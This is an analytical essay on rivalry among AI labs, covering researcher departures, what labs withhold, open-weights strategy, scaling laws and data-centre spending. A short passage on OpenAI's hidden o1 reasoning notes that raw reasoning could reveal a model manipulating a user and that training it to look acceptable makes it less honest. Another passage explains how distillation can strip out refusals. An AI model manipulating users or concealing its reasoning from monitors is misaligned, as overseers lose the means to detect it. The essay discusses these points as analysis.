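The number of hires per departure makes fast-growing labs look better at keeping people than they are. At Anthropic's rates of 152% annual growth and 22 hires per departure, a lab that starts a year with 100 researchers would lose about seven people. At OpenAI's rates, it would lose about 21. Anthropic still does better, but by a factor of about three rather than four. These estimates are rough because the growth rates are averages over several years and the hiring ratios cover 2025.

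DeepMind may also be gaining specialists in language models and multimodal systems, which handle images or sound as well as text, even though Zeki reports a net loss in these fields. Zeki bases this on shares, since these specialists made up 19.2% of leavers but only 15.6% of joiners. If two people join for each one who leaves, DeepMind would lose about 19 of these specialists in 100 departures and gain about 31 in 200 arrivals, so their number would rise even as their share of the staff fell. Demis Hassabis said in June 2026 that Google still won its "fair share of the top talent" (Albergotti, 2026, *DeepMind Chief Demis Hassabis says Google’s still winning AI talent*). Two months later he gave up day-to-day control of DeepMind to become its chairman.

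Some of the researchers who left were exceptional, which a headcount doesn't show. Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models, went to OpenAI in June. Google had earlier paid more than $2 billion to hire him and part of his team at Character.ai, Axios reports. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis for the protein-predicting system AlphaFold, left for Anthropic within a day of Shazeer's departure.

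It is hard to tell from these moves whether researchers prefer the lab that seems to be winning, the one that pays best or the one they trust most. Anthropic was growing quickly, preparing to sell shares and presenting itself as the careful lab, so all three motives would have led people there. Meta is a better test of whether money attracts researchers, because it was behind when it made its largest offers. Nearly as many people left DeepMind for Meta as for Anthropic, which suggests that pay and compute can attract people to a lab that isn't ahead. But Meta hired far fewer people for each one it lost than Anthropic or OpenAI did, so it may have been better at attracting people than at keeping them.

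Personal loyalty also affects where researchers go. Two other AlphaFold researchers soon followed Jumper to Anthropic, and Meta hired two of Pang's former colleagues from Apple after hiring him. One large offer can therefore bring in several people who know how to work together, which may partly explain why labs pay so much for a well-known leader.

Researchers who move from the leader to a follower help the follower catch up. If they mostly move to the lab they expect to win, as some who left DeepMind may have done, the leader gains its rivals' knowledge and best people, and its lead could grow. New companies counter this concentration by spreading experience among more competitors. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's long-time chief scientist, left with three senior colleagues to start Discovery Loop.

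AI may eventually make labs less dependent on the people they now compete for. Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to Mint, and the company says its models do a growing part of its research. But as long as people direct the work, each person will direct more of it, so losing one could set a lab back more than it does now.

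## Secrecy: what labs stopped publishing, and why

Researchers who change jobs take much of a lab's knowledge with them, so a lab that stops publishing can slow its competitors down but can't stop them. When leads last only weeks or months, even a short delay helps. But a lab may also withhold information because criminals could use it, or because publishing it could cause the company to lose a lawsuit.

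A lab can withhold several kinds of thing:

- a model's weights, which let anyone run it, alter it and remove its safeguards
- the recipe, meaning the model's architecture and size, its training data, the compute used and the training methods
- the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers
- test results, including embarrassing ones
- the existence of models that only the lab's own staff use

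Attackers and competitors want different things from this list. Someone who wants to send convincing fraudulent emails needs a working model, and could do little with the details of a training run that would be very expensive to repeat. A competitor that already has the chips could use those details at once. So if labs keep secrets mainly for safety, we would expect them to hide what helps attackers and publish what helps outsiders check on them, whereas labs concerned mainly with rivalry would hide whatever helps competitors, even if attackers couldn't use it. This test works less well for hostile governments, which may have enough chips to repeat the training run themselves.

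### From hiding the model to hiding the recipe

OpenAI's first famous refusal to release a model came in 2019, when it announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications*. The company withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", such as misleading news articles, impersonation, spam and phishing. It released a much smaller version and a technical paper, but not the dataset or the training code.

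The announcement still described much of how OpenAI had built the model, including its size, basic design and training objective (predicting the next word). OpenAI also said that the training text was 40 gigabytes from 8 million web pages, which it had found by following links that Reddit users had rated well. OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but it wanted to limit how many did so at first and give people time to discuss the risks.

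Three months later it released a version with 345 million parameters and gave the two larger versions to partners in AI and security. It reasoned in part that many other groups could already train an equally good model, so withholding the 345-million-parameter version would achieve less.

In March 2023 OpenAI did roughly the opposite with GPT-4, letting customers use the model but publishing almost nothing about how to build one. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) left out the model's size and architecture, the hardware and compute, the dataset and the training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". OpenAI had kept back what an attacker would want in 2019, and now it also kept back what would help a competitor.

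OpenAI had a good safety reason to keep GPT-4's weights on its own servers, where it could refuse requests and ban users. Safety is a much less convincing reason for withholding the number of parameters, because it is hard to see how a criminal could use that information.

In *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*, Vincent quotes Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, on the reasons for the company's secrecy. Sutskever said that GPT-4 had taken almost the whole company a very long time to build, and that many other companies wanted to do the same thing. He added that "the safety side is not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected this to change as models became more dangerous. This is unusually good evidence that rivalry drove the decision, because a lab has more to gain from exaggerating its concern for safety than from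 admitting that it fears competitors.

Sutskever also said of OpenAI's early openness, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." But he had already expected OpenAI to share less later when he wrote his 2016 email to Elon Musk, so competition after ChatGPT may have brought the change forward. That email was not public in 2023, and Fortune (2023) reports that one start-up founder suggested asking whether OpenAI would "consider a name change".

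Some of the information that OpenAI withheld would have helped safety researchers. In its launch post, *GPT-4*, OpenAI wrote that it had accurately predicted the model's training performance, and called this kind of foresight critical for safety. To reproduce the prediction fully, other researchers would have needed details such as the model's size and compute. Competitors would have wanted the same details, and OpenAI withheld them from everyone.

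Labs may also keep their training data secret to avoid copyright claims. When Vincent asked Sutskever whether this was OpenAI's reason, Sutskever replied that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason as the number of parameters. He did not answer when asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) notes that Anthropic later settled one copyright case, Bartz v. Anthropic, for $1.5 billion. With that much money at stake, even a lab with no competitors would hesitate to list its sources.

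### Hidden reasoning and distillation

In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model it had trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 solved 74% of the problems in a hard American school mathematics exam on its first try, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. But users saw only a summary of the reasoning, which the model also wrote. OpenAI said it had weighed "user experience, competitive advantage, and the option to pursue the chain of thought monitoring" in deciding not to show the full reasoning.

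According to the argument about monitoring, a model's raw reasoning might reveal that it is trying to manipulate a user, but only if the model writes freely. OpenAI therefore must not train the model to make its reasoning look acceptable. The raw text may then contain things that OpenAI does not want customers to see, so it hides the text.

The last step is weak because OpenAI could show people the reasoning without training the model on their reactions. A defender could reply that complaints about offensive reasoning would push the company to clean it up, making the reasoning less honest. That is a reason to hide the text from ordinary customers, but it does not explain why outside researchers, who would be looking for the same warning signs as OpenAI, should not see it. OpenAI had shared a model selectively before, when it gave the largest versions of GPT-2 to chosen partners.

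In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison interprets "competitive advantage" as a wish to stop other companies from training their models on o1's reasoning. This would be a form of distillation, for which reasoning is especially valuable. A model trained only on the answer to a mathematics problem, which may be a single number, learns very little about how to solve the next one, but it can learn from every step of the reasoning, which may have a hundred steps. By hiding the reasoning, a lab can sell its answers while withholding much of what would be useful for copying its model.

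A lab can object to distillation on both commercial and security grounds. A competitor gets the results of expensive research for the price of a customer account. The security risk is that the competitor can leave out of its training data the answers in which the original model refused dangerous requests, and so reproduce some of the model's ability without its safeguards. If the competitor then publishes the weights, nobody can withdraw the new model or monitor how people use it. Distillation could also help a country that cannot buy enough advanced chips to do the research itself.

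The commercial objection applies more widely than the security objection. A lab loses sales when a competitor copies its model's skill at accounting, but copying is a security problem mainly when the model can do something dangerous. OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning on every subject, which fits the commercial objection better, although security concerns might also lead a lab to hide everything because harmless reasoning would be difficult to separate from dangerous reasoning. A lab worried only about security could also check who its customers are and show more to the ones it trusts.

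Hiding the reasoning is also a drawback for honest customers. Willison, who builds software that uses language models, was unhappy with the decision because it made the models harder to interpret.

### Google DeepMind's delayed papers

Google's researchers published the transformer in 2017, and two years later OpenAI built GPT-2 on that design. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that Google DeepMind had since made it harder to publish research. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes one researcher as saying, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

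According to the same account, the lab delays "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months, and researchers often have to persuade several colleagues that a paper should be published. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that some papers never appear. Fortune (2026) describes the purpose as keeping competitors from benefiting.

A six-month publication delay is longer than the average gap between the best closed and open-weights models in 2026, so competitors may have already worked out what a delayed paper describes. A delay chosen for safety would more sensibly depend on how dangerous the findings are and end when defenders are ready.

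Former staff told the Financial Times that DeepMind also held back research that showed Google's own models performing badly and research that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. A company in a race has an obvious reason to hide its own poor results. Its reason for hiding a competitor's is less clear, since publishing them could win customers. DeepMind may have wanted to avoid looking petty or prompting OpenAI to publish weaknesses in Google's models. If the weaknesses were security flaws, it may also have had a safety reason. Customers would have benefited from knowing about the weaknesses in both companies' models.

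These accounts come from anonymous scientists, some of whom may resent having had a paper blocked. The critics have interests too, since small companies benefit a great deal from research that a large lab pays for and gives away. The head of Iris.ai, a European AI start-up, warned that the restrictions would stifle innovation, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

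### How much companies disclose

Researchers from Stanford, Princeton and other universities have measured how open AI companies are since 2023. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index gives a company one point for each of 100 kinds of information it discloses about its main model. In the latest edition, 34 points concern how the company built the model, such as the data and compute it used, 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern how people use it. According to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the researchers let companies respond to their scores before publishing them.

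| Edition | Where the information came from | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Public sources | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | Reports that companies submitted | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | Reports from seven companies; the researchers' own searches for six | 13 | 41 | 95 |

The December 2025 edition was still the latest when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) described it this October. Exame advises caution about the drop from 58 to 40 because the researchers changed the criteria and made several stricter, so a company could lose points without disclosing any less. The 2024 average is also a high baseline, because companies that filled in the researchers' forms that year revealed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 points, which accounts for much of the rise since 2023. The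 average barely changed between the 2023 and 2025 editions.

Some evidence of a decline does not depend on the criteria. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that it had used 6 × 10²³ operations to train its model, but gave no figure in 2025.

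The stricter criteria also applied to every company, so they cannot easily explain why some lost many more points than others. The table covers the six companies that appear in all three editions.

| Company | Place among the six, 2023 | Place among the six, 2025 | Change in score, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 5th | 1st | Down by less than 10 |
| Anthropic | 4th | 2nd | Down 5 |
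| Google | 3rd | 3rd | Down 6 |
| Amazon | 6th | 4th | Down 2 |
| OpenAI | 2nd | 5th | Down 14 |
| Meta | 1st | 6th | Down 29 |

Companies that write their own reports tend to score considerably higher. Anthropic did not submit one in 2025, so its score may understate what it was willing to disclose.

Wan and colleagues found that companies reveal least about training data, training compute, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. Six companies, including Amazon, Google, OpenAI and xAI, earned no points for disclosing basic information about their models, such as size. Most of the information that companies withhold would be much more useful to competitors than to criminals.

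Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes the companies' transparency scores mainly to how much each one chooses to prioritise transparency, rather than to pressure on the whole industry. IBM scored 95 and xAI 14, and it is hard to argue that competition forces companies to be secretive when IBM discloses almost everything.

But none of the three high scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, is trying to build the most capable model in the world. All three sell mainly to businesses, which may insist on knowing what they are buying. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon rank in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these five companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain nothing from a high one. They seem to share that incentive, but it could come from their customers as easily as from the race. Amazon fits neither explanation neatly, because it sells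 mainly to businesses and says it is comfortable with others leading at the frontier, yet it discloses little more than its competitors.

Many of the points that companies miss are for information that has nothing to do with rivals or attackers, such as their policy on whistleblowers or how they report security incidents. Companies most likely leave this information out because nobody makes them publish it.

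The Index covers only each company's flagship model, so a lab could earn a high score while its own staff used a much stronger model that the public had never heard of.

Labs sometimes publish an impressive number that reveals little. OpenAI used more than 100,000 graphics processors to train Astra, but the total compute also depends on how fast the chips were, how busy they were and how long the run lasted. If each chip could do 10¹⁵ operations a second and spent 40% of its time on useful work, the cluster would do about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations a day and pass AI21's 2024 figure in a little over four hours. A 30-day run would use about 10²⁶ operations and a 120-day run four times as many, but a competitor or regulator who knew only the number of chips could not tell which run had taken place.

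### Sorting the secrets by motive

The ratings in this table are rough judgements, but they show in which cases a lab motivated by safety would behave differently from one motivated by rivalry.

| What a lab could share | Value to attackers | Value to competitors | Value to outside checkers | What leading labs mostly do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | High | High | High | Keep those of their best models |
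| Architecture, size and compute | Low | High | Medium | Withhold |
| Training data | Low | High | High | Withhold |
| New training methods | Usually low | High | Medium | Delay or withhold |
| Raw reasoning | Medium | High | High | Hide or summarise |
| Test results | Low, except details of attacks | Medium | High | Publish a selection |
| News of internal models | Low | High | High | Disclose when they choose |
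| Safety research | Usually low | Low | High | Often publish |

Safety and competition both give a lab reason to keep its weights private, so closed weights are weak evidence of which motive it has. Secrecy about training data, model size and compute is better evidence. The leading labs withhold these details, which would help competitors a great deal but be of little use to most attackers. Competition therefore explains this secrecy better than safety does, though the risk of lawsuits is a further reason to hide the data.

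The one respectable safety argument for hiding methods is Bostrom's, that openness leaves the leader less time to make its system safe. Outsiders cannot tell whether a lab is hiding its methods for this reason or to protect its profits, but a lab concerned about safety could still show them in confidence to people who do not build models. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it planned to share further technical details of GPT-4 with outsiders who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

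Publishing safety research helps, but labs that do so while hiding everything else could be acting out of concern for safety or to protect a competitive lead. For example, on the day OpenAI withheld GPT-4's design, it released its testing software, OpenAI Evals, for free so that anyone could report the model's faults. OpenAI gave up little by releasing the software, and it gained unpaid testers.

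Labs disclose less when the information could embarrass them. Wan and colleagues found that companies publish plenty of test results but often too little about their methods for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model trained on the questions can score well from memory, so this information would let outsiders check a lab's claims, while being almost useless to an attacker.

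Withholding something it could sell is a better sign that a lab is concerned about safety. In November 2026 OpenAI limited its cybersecurity model to vetted users, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026). The danger of such a model lies mainly in what its users can do with it, and the restriction keeps out paying customers as well as criminals. OpenAI may also be protecting itself from blame or regulators, but fear of competitors would be a poor explanation, since a competitor could serve the customers OpenAI turned away.

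### Why some competitors give their models away

Rivalry does not always produce secrecy. DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Mistral compete with the leading American labs and still let people download models, probably because a follower loses less from openness than a leader does, and gains more.

A lab with the best model can charge a high price for it, and would lose that income if anyone could run it for free. A lab with the fourth-best model loses less by releasing it, because it could not charge much anyway and the leaders have little to learn from a weaker model. Releasing the model also attracts users who would otherwise never have tried it. Some of them improve the model, write software for it or find its faults. Others choose it because they can run it on their own computers and do not have to send their data to a company in China or the United States.

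Followers can also hurt the leaders by publishing the weights of their own models. Any company with suitable chips can then offer those models to customers, and competition between these companies pushes down the price. The leaders then have to cut their own prices or prove that their models are worth the difference. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the best open model is three points behind the closed leader on a widely used index, at 60% of the price. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but its September ranking also shows the closed labs ahead, with their models in the first four places and open models in the next four.

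Labs that release a model's weights do not necessarily disclose how they trained it. Mozilla examined 16 notable open models and found that none came with the full information about training data that the accepted definition of open-source AI requires. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged only 30 on the 2025 Transparency Index, although all three had published model weights. So the followers give away weights, which brings them users, and keep the knowledge that would help another lab overtake them. Rivalry would explain this pattern better than a simple belief in openness.

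A company's commitment to open weights can also be limited. Wan and colleagues did not count Mistral among the developers of open models in 2025, because they judged each company by its flagship model and Mistral's was not open. Mozilla's ranking has a separate category for weights that a developer has promised but not yet released.

Meta has changed its approach the most. It came first in the 2023 Transparency Index with its open Llama models. By 2025 its score had halved, although people could still download its models. Meta had therefore become more secretive about how it built them before it closed the weights. In April 2026 it replaced Llama with Muse Spark, a closed model. In August it released Muse Glimmer, an open-weights model, and Mark Zuckerberg called for lower American barriers to open models.

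Meta could afford to be open at first partly because it had advertising income. Giving Llama away cost it few sales and gave people a free alternative to competitors' products. By 2026 Meta had spent enormous sums on researchers and chips and was seeking outside money, so it had more reason to sell its best model. It was not the clear leader when it closed that model, so a lab's hopes of leading may matter as much as its actual position. Muse Glimmer suggests that a company can use a closed model to earn money and an open one to attract developers.

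In 2025, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* raised the possibility that OpenAI's move away from openness had been unnecessary and had even hurt its business. Altman hinted that the company would release open models again.

Trailing labs that publish their weights also limit what a careful lab can achieve by keeping its own private. Mozilla estimates that open models can handle tasks of a given length about 4.4 months after closed ones. If that holds for dangerous abilities, a leading lab that withholds its weights delays the spread of those abilities by a few months. The delay may be very useful if defenders spend it repairing vulnerable software, much as OpenAI hoped to give people time to prepare for GPT-2. But the lab cannot keep attackers from getting the abilities for long unless the trailing labs also stop publishing weights. According to Mozilla, Washington debated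 a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

### What outsiders lose

People who cannot see how a company built a model have to judge it by its behaviour. Ben Schmidt, an executive at the AI company Nomic, complained in 2023 that without knowing GPT-4's training data he could not tell where it was likely to fail. He told Vincent that he would not trust a self-driving car whose makers had trained it only in places without snow.

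More people are now in Schmidt's position. Stanford's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, found that most notable models come from companies and that developers rarely release their training code. Among the models it tracked in 2025, the most common form of release was an interface for sending requests to the developer's servers, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). Academics can test such a model from outside, but they cannot repeat the training to find out why it behaves as it does, and the developer can change or withdraw it mid-study.

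Sutskever accepted that this objection had some merit. If more people studied the models, he told Vincent, "we would learn more about them, and that would be good". OpenAI gave some academic institutions access for this reason. Such arrangements help, but the company chooses who gets access and can avoid researchers likely to criticise it.

Jess Whittlestone, then head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought OpenAI had good reasons for not sharing more about GPT-4, but she objected to a single company making that decision. She wanted agreed rules on what labs should publish, and a larger role for independent bodies in judging whether to release a model. Under such rules, a lab could keep a dangerous detail from the public without being the only judge of whether it was dangerous.

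### What labs lose by hiding from one another

Secrecy also makes it harder for labs to agree to be careful, because each may fear that another is getting ahead unseen, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Competitors can see only the products a lab has released, so they can't confirm that it has slowed down, even if it has.

Labs have some private channels for sharing information. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that in March 2025 announced an agreement to share safety information. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) points out that the public knows very little about how the agreement works. Also in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in a pilot. Felstead suggests that labs could go further by telling one another about accidents and near misses, pooling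 computing power for safety tests, or agreeing to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold.

Competition law discourages some cooperation between labs. If several labs agreed to delay their next models, a regulator might treat this as an illegal agreement to restrict supply, and exchanging confidential plans could raise similar suspicions. Until 2024, American regulators had guidelines recognising that competitors sometimes need to work together. That year, Anthropic asked for clearer guidance on what AI companies could do jointly for safety. Felstead thinks the possibility of a competition case may deter labs even from cooperation the law allows.

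This gives labs a reason, apart from rivalry and danger, to keep secrets from one another. It is a weaker reason to keep them from the public, because a lab can publish a safety method or an accident report without agreeing anything with a competitor. It also does not stop a lab from showing its internal models to an independent inspector. An inspector with access to several labs could confirm how far each had progressed without passing on its methods, provided every lab trusted the inspector to keep quiet.

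## Compute: whether labs scale because it works or because rivals do

A lab with rivals has a reason to prefer chips to ideas, because a researcher who leaves can take a discovery along but not a data centre. A lab without rivals would also buy chips, though, if more compute reliably produced better models, and since 2020 researchers have had evidence that it does.

### What the scaling laws predict

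A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and learns to predict the next one. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible token. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave that token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how loss falls as models grow. Most of them worked at OpenAI. They fitted one formula for each resource, on the assumption that only that resource was scarce:

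- L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076, where N is the number of parameters
- L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095, where D is the number of tokens in the training text
- L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050, where C is compute in petaflop-days (one petaflop-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day)

The large constants depend on how the researchers split the text into tokens, so the exponents matter more. Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. If the loss starts at 2.0, the model typically gives the right token a probability of 13.5%, and ten times the compute raises that to about 17%. Halving the loss would take 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute.

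Improvement required large increases in scale, but the trend was steady. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of deviation from it at the largest scales they tested, though they noted that it must flatten out before the loss reaches zero. They also found that the network's shape, such as its depth or width, made little difference.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) advised labs to use extra compute mostly for bigger models. It recommended that a lab with ten times the compute make its model 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. GPT-3 and several other large models of the next two years were each trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

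DeepMind researchers showed in 2022 that this was a mistake. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a single formula for size and data together:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the model trains on more text. A, B, α and β are constants the researchers estimated from their results.

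Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations, and a lab with a fixed compute budget can train a larger model only by using less text. The loss is lowest where αA/N^α equals βB/D^β, because there 1% more parameters would reduce the loss as much as 1% more text. The fitted α and β were close to each other, so model size and text should grow at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, a lab should train a model roughly 3.2 times as large on 3.2 times as much text.

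Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for reducing the size of the adjustments in every training run, regardless of its length. This made short runs look worse than they could have been. Most of their models were also very small.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested the new formula by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. That took 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or about 6 × 10²³ operations. DeepMind had used about the same amount of compute to train Gopher, a model four times the size, and Chinchilla beat it on a wide range of tests. The improvement came from a better training recipe and required no extra chips. DeepMind published the recipe, so its competitors could use it too.

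Labs soon moved away from Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter because it minimises only the compute used in training. A smaller model also takes less compute each time someone uses it, so a lab that expects many customers has good reason to train a small model for a long time. Meta reportedly trained a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times what the ratio calls for, according to *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024). Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, a third of what training takes. Users of this Llama model would therefore need to put about 45 trillion tokens through it, three times the number it was trained on, to use about as much compute as its training did.

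### More compute after training, and during the answer

Since 2024 labs have also scaled up reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. They also let models use more compute while answering. OpenAI reported that o1, its first model of this kind, improved steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more compute spent on answering.

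o1 solved 74% of the problems on the school mathematics exam with one attempt at each, and 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts. It solved 93% when a scoring program ranked 1,000 attempts. Using 64 times the compute removed about a third of the remaining errors, so returns diminish here as well. But a customer with a very valuable problem may be willing to pay 64 times as much to solve it.

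This changed how a shortage of chips affects a lab. When training was the main expense, a lab short of chips had a weaker model. Now it may also be unable to run a strong model at full effort or offer it to everyone who wants it.

### Why scaling suits a race

A lab can forecast a large model's loss from small training runs before it orders the chips, so it can tell investors roughly what loss their money will buy. It can't predict when its researchers will have a new idea in the same way. Compute also helps latecomers, because a company with enough money can rent a cluster without first making the discoveries its rivals made.

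Chips are also scarce, so a lab that buys them can hold back a competitor. In *Future in motion*, Muppidi and Huang quote Erik Bernhardsson, whose company sells computing power: "Anthropic is gobbling up a lot of the capacity." A lab that expects a shortage has a reason to sign contracts before its rivals do, even for chips it doesn't need yet.

The formulas also imply that competing this way is expensive. By Kaplan's exponent, a lab that uses twice as much compute as an equally skilled rival gets a loss only 3.4% lower, and the rival can close that gap by doubling its own compute. A small difference in loss may still matter a great deal to customers, because loss is an average over all kinds of text and a poor measure of any particular skill. For example, most words in a mathematical proof are easy to predict, so a model can have a low loss and still get the few hard words wrong, which makes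 the proof useless.

### Scaling worked before most companies paid for it

The first scaling laws and GPT-3 both appeared in 2020, but according to Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, the big technology companies didn't start spending then, so proof that scaling works was not enough. Jeff Dean urged Google's researchers to pool their compute and train one giant model, but Google's leaders did not adopt the idea until ChatGPT frightened them. Researchers at Meta also asked for more compute, but their leaders weren't interested.

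Alphabet's capital expenditure rose from $6.9 billion in the second quarter of 2023 to $13.2 billion a year later, according to Fierce Network. By the third quarter of 2026 it was $51.4 billion.

The scaling laws predicted only loss, and in 2020 nobody knew how much money a lower loss was worth. Hao reports that Chinese companies, too, began paying for very large models only after ChatGPT convinced them that they could earn the money back. Technical evidence alone evidently did not persuade most companies to spend, but ChatGPT did. Since ChatGPT was both a new rival and proof of a market, its effect does not show whether companies were responding to the competition or to the market.

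OpenAI is the exception, since it scaled before there was much of a market. But from the beginning, its leaders were motivated both by a belief that scaling worked and by competition. Dario Amodei, who guided the work on Kaplan's paper, wanted GPT-3 to be as large as possible to lengthen OpenAI's lead, according to Hao.

### The argument from regret

Company leaders often defend their spending by comparing the risk of spending too much with the risk of spending too little. In September 2025 Mark Zuckerberg said it would be "very unfortunate" if Meta misspent a couple of hundred billion dollars, but that building too slowly was the greater risk. If Meta planned for superintelligence in five years and it turned out to be possible in three, he said, the company would be "out of position" for the most important technology in history (Fortune, 2025).

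Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and Alphabet, had made much the same case in July 2024. When an analyst asked him about overbuilding, he said "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting", according to Sherwood News. He added that "not investing to be in the front here has a much more significant downside", NZ Herald reports. He thought Google could find other uses for any surplus equipment.

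As a hypothetical example, suppose a company can spend $200 billion on compute and will win a prize worth $2 trillion if scale decides the contest. The bet is profitable on average if the chance that scale decides it is more than 10%. If the company could recover half of its money by using the equipment for something else, the break-even chance would fall to 5%.

But rivals can make the same calculation. If four companies each spend $200 billion and have equal chances of winning, each can expect a profit only if the chance that scale matters is above 40%. With ten companies, each could expect only to break even if scale were certain to matter. Each company also has to guess how many others will spend, and a company that ignores its rivals will overestimate its odds.

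The argument is much weaker for a company with no rivals. Suppose the same $2 trillion arrives evenly over 20 years. A monopolist that built too slowly and started two years late would lose $200 billion, whereas a company in a race could lose the whole $2 trillion to someone else. The monopolist should spend the extra $200 billion only if it is sure that it would otherwise be late. So when executives say that underspending is the greater risk, they are usually assuming that another company would take what they missed. Pichai assumes this fairly plainly in his remark about being in front.

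Another problem is that this reasoning sets no limit on spending. A leader who thinks the prize is worth $20 trillion needs only a 1% chance of winning it to justify the same $200 billion, and outsiders can't check the prize's value or the odds. If AI revenue falls short, more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure spending could lose value by 2030, according to an estimate by the research firm Gartner in The Business Times' *AI spending fears threaten to swamp Big Tech’s strong earnings* (2026).

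Shareholders have become more skeptical of higher spending. In October 2026 Meta raised its future spending commitments by $125 billion, to $825 billion, and its shares fell 6.1% the next day. A portfolio manager told The Business Times that investors had "absolutely no patience right now for higher capex". Meta is therefore probably not spending this much merely to please the stock market.

### How much the companies spend

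Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, according to figures compiled by the Financial Times. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their planned spending for 2026 at $720–740 billion. Most of this spending is on data centres and chips, though Amazon's total also includes its retail business.

| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October | Spent in the third quarter |
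|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $51.4 billion |
| Microsoft | At least $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion | $45.2 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | $34.9 billion |
| Total | At least $640 billion | $720–740 billion | $210 billion |

Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after these investments, was $62 billion over the latest 12 months, down 70% from a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative for all except Microsoft. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that Bank of America thinks the largest data-centre companies could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their businesses would bring in. They would have to borrow the difference or sell shares.

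OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute, so their plans take the form of contracts. These contracts overlap with the table above because Google, Amazon and Microsoft build some of the data centres that the labs rent.

In February 2026, OpenAI gave investors a compute spending target of about $600 billion, and a July presentation put the figure at $856 billion, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. Another report in July said $750 billion by 2030, an increase that Hess (2026) describes in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* as an attempt to give OpenAI's models an edge. The investment firm Bernstein added up OpenAI's disclosed contracts and got only $614 billion by 2030, according to 杨 (2026) in *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*. Delays or cancellations could lower that total further.

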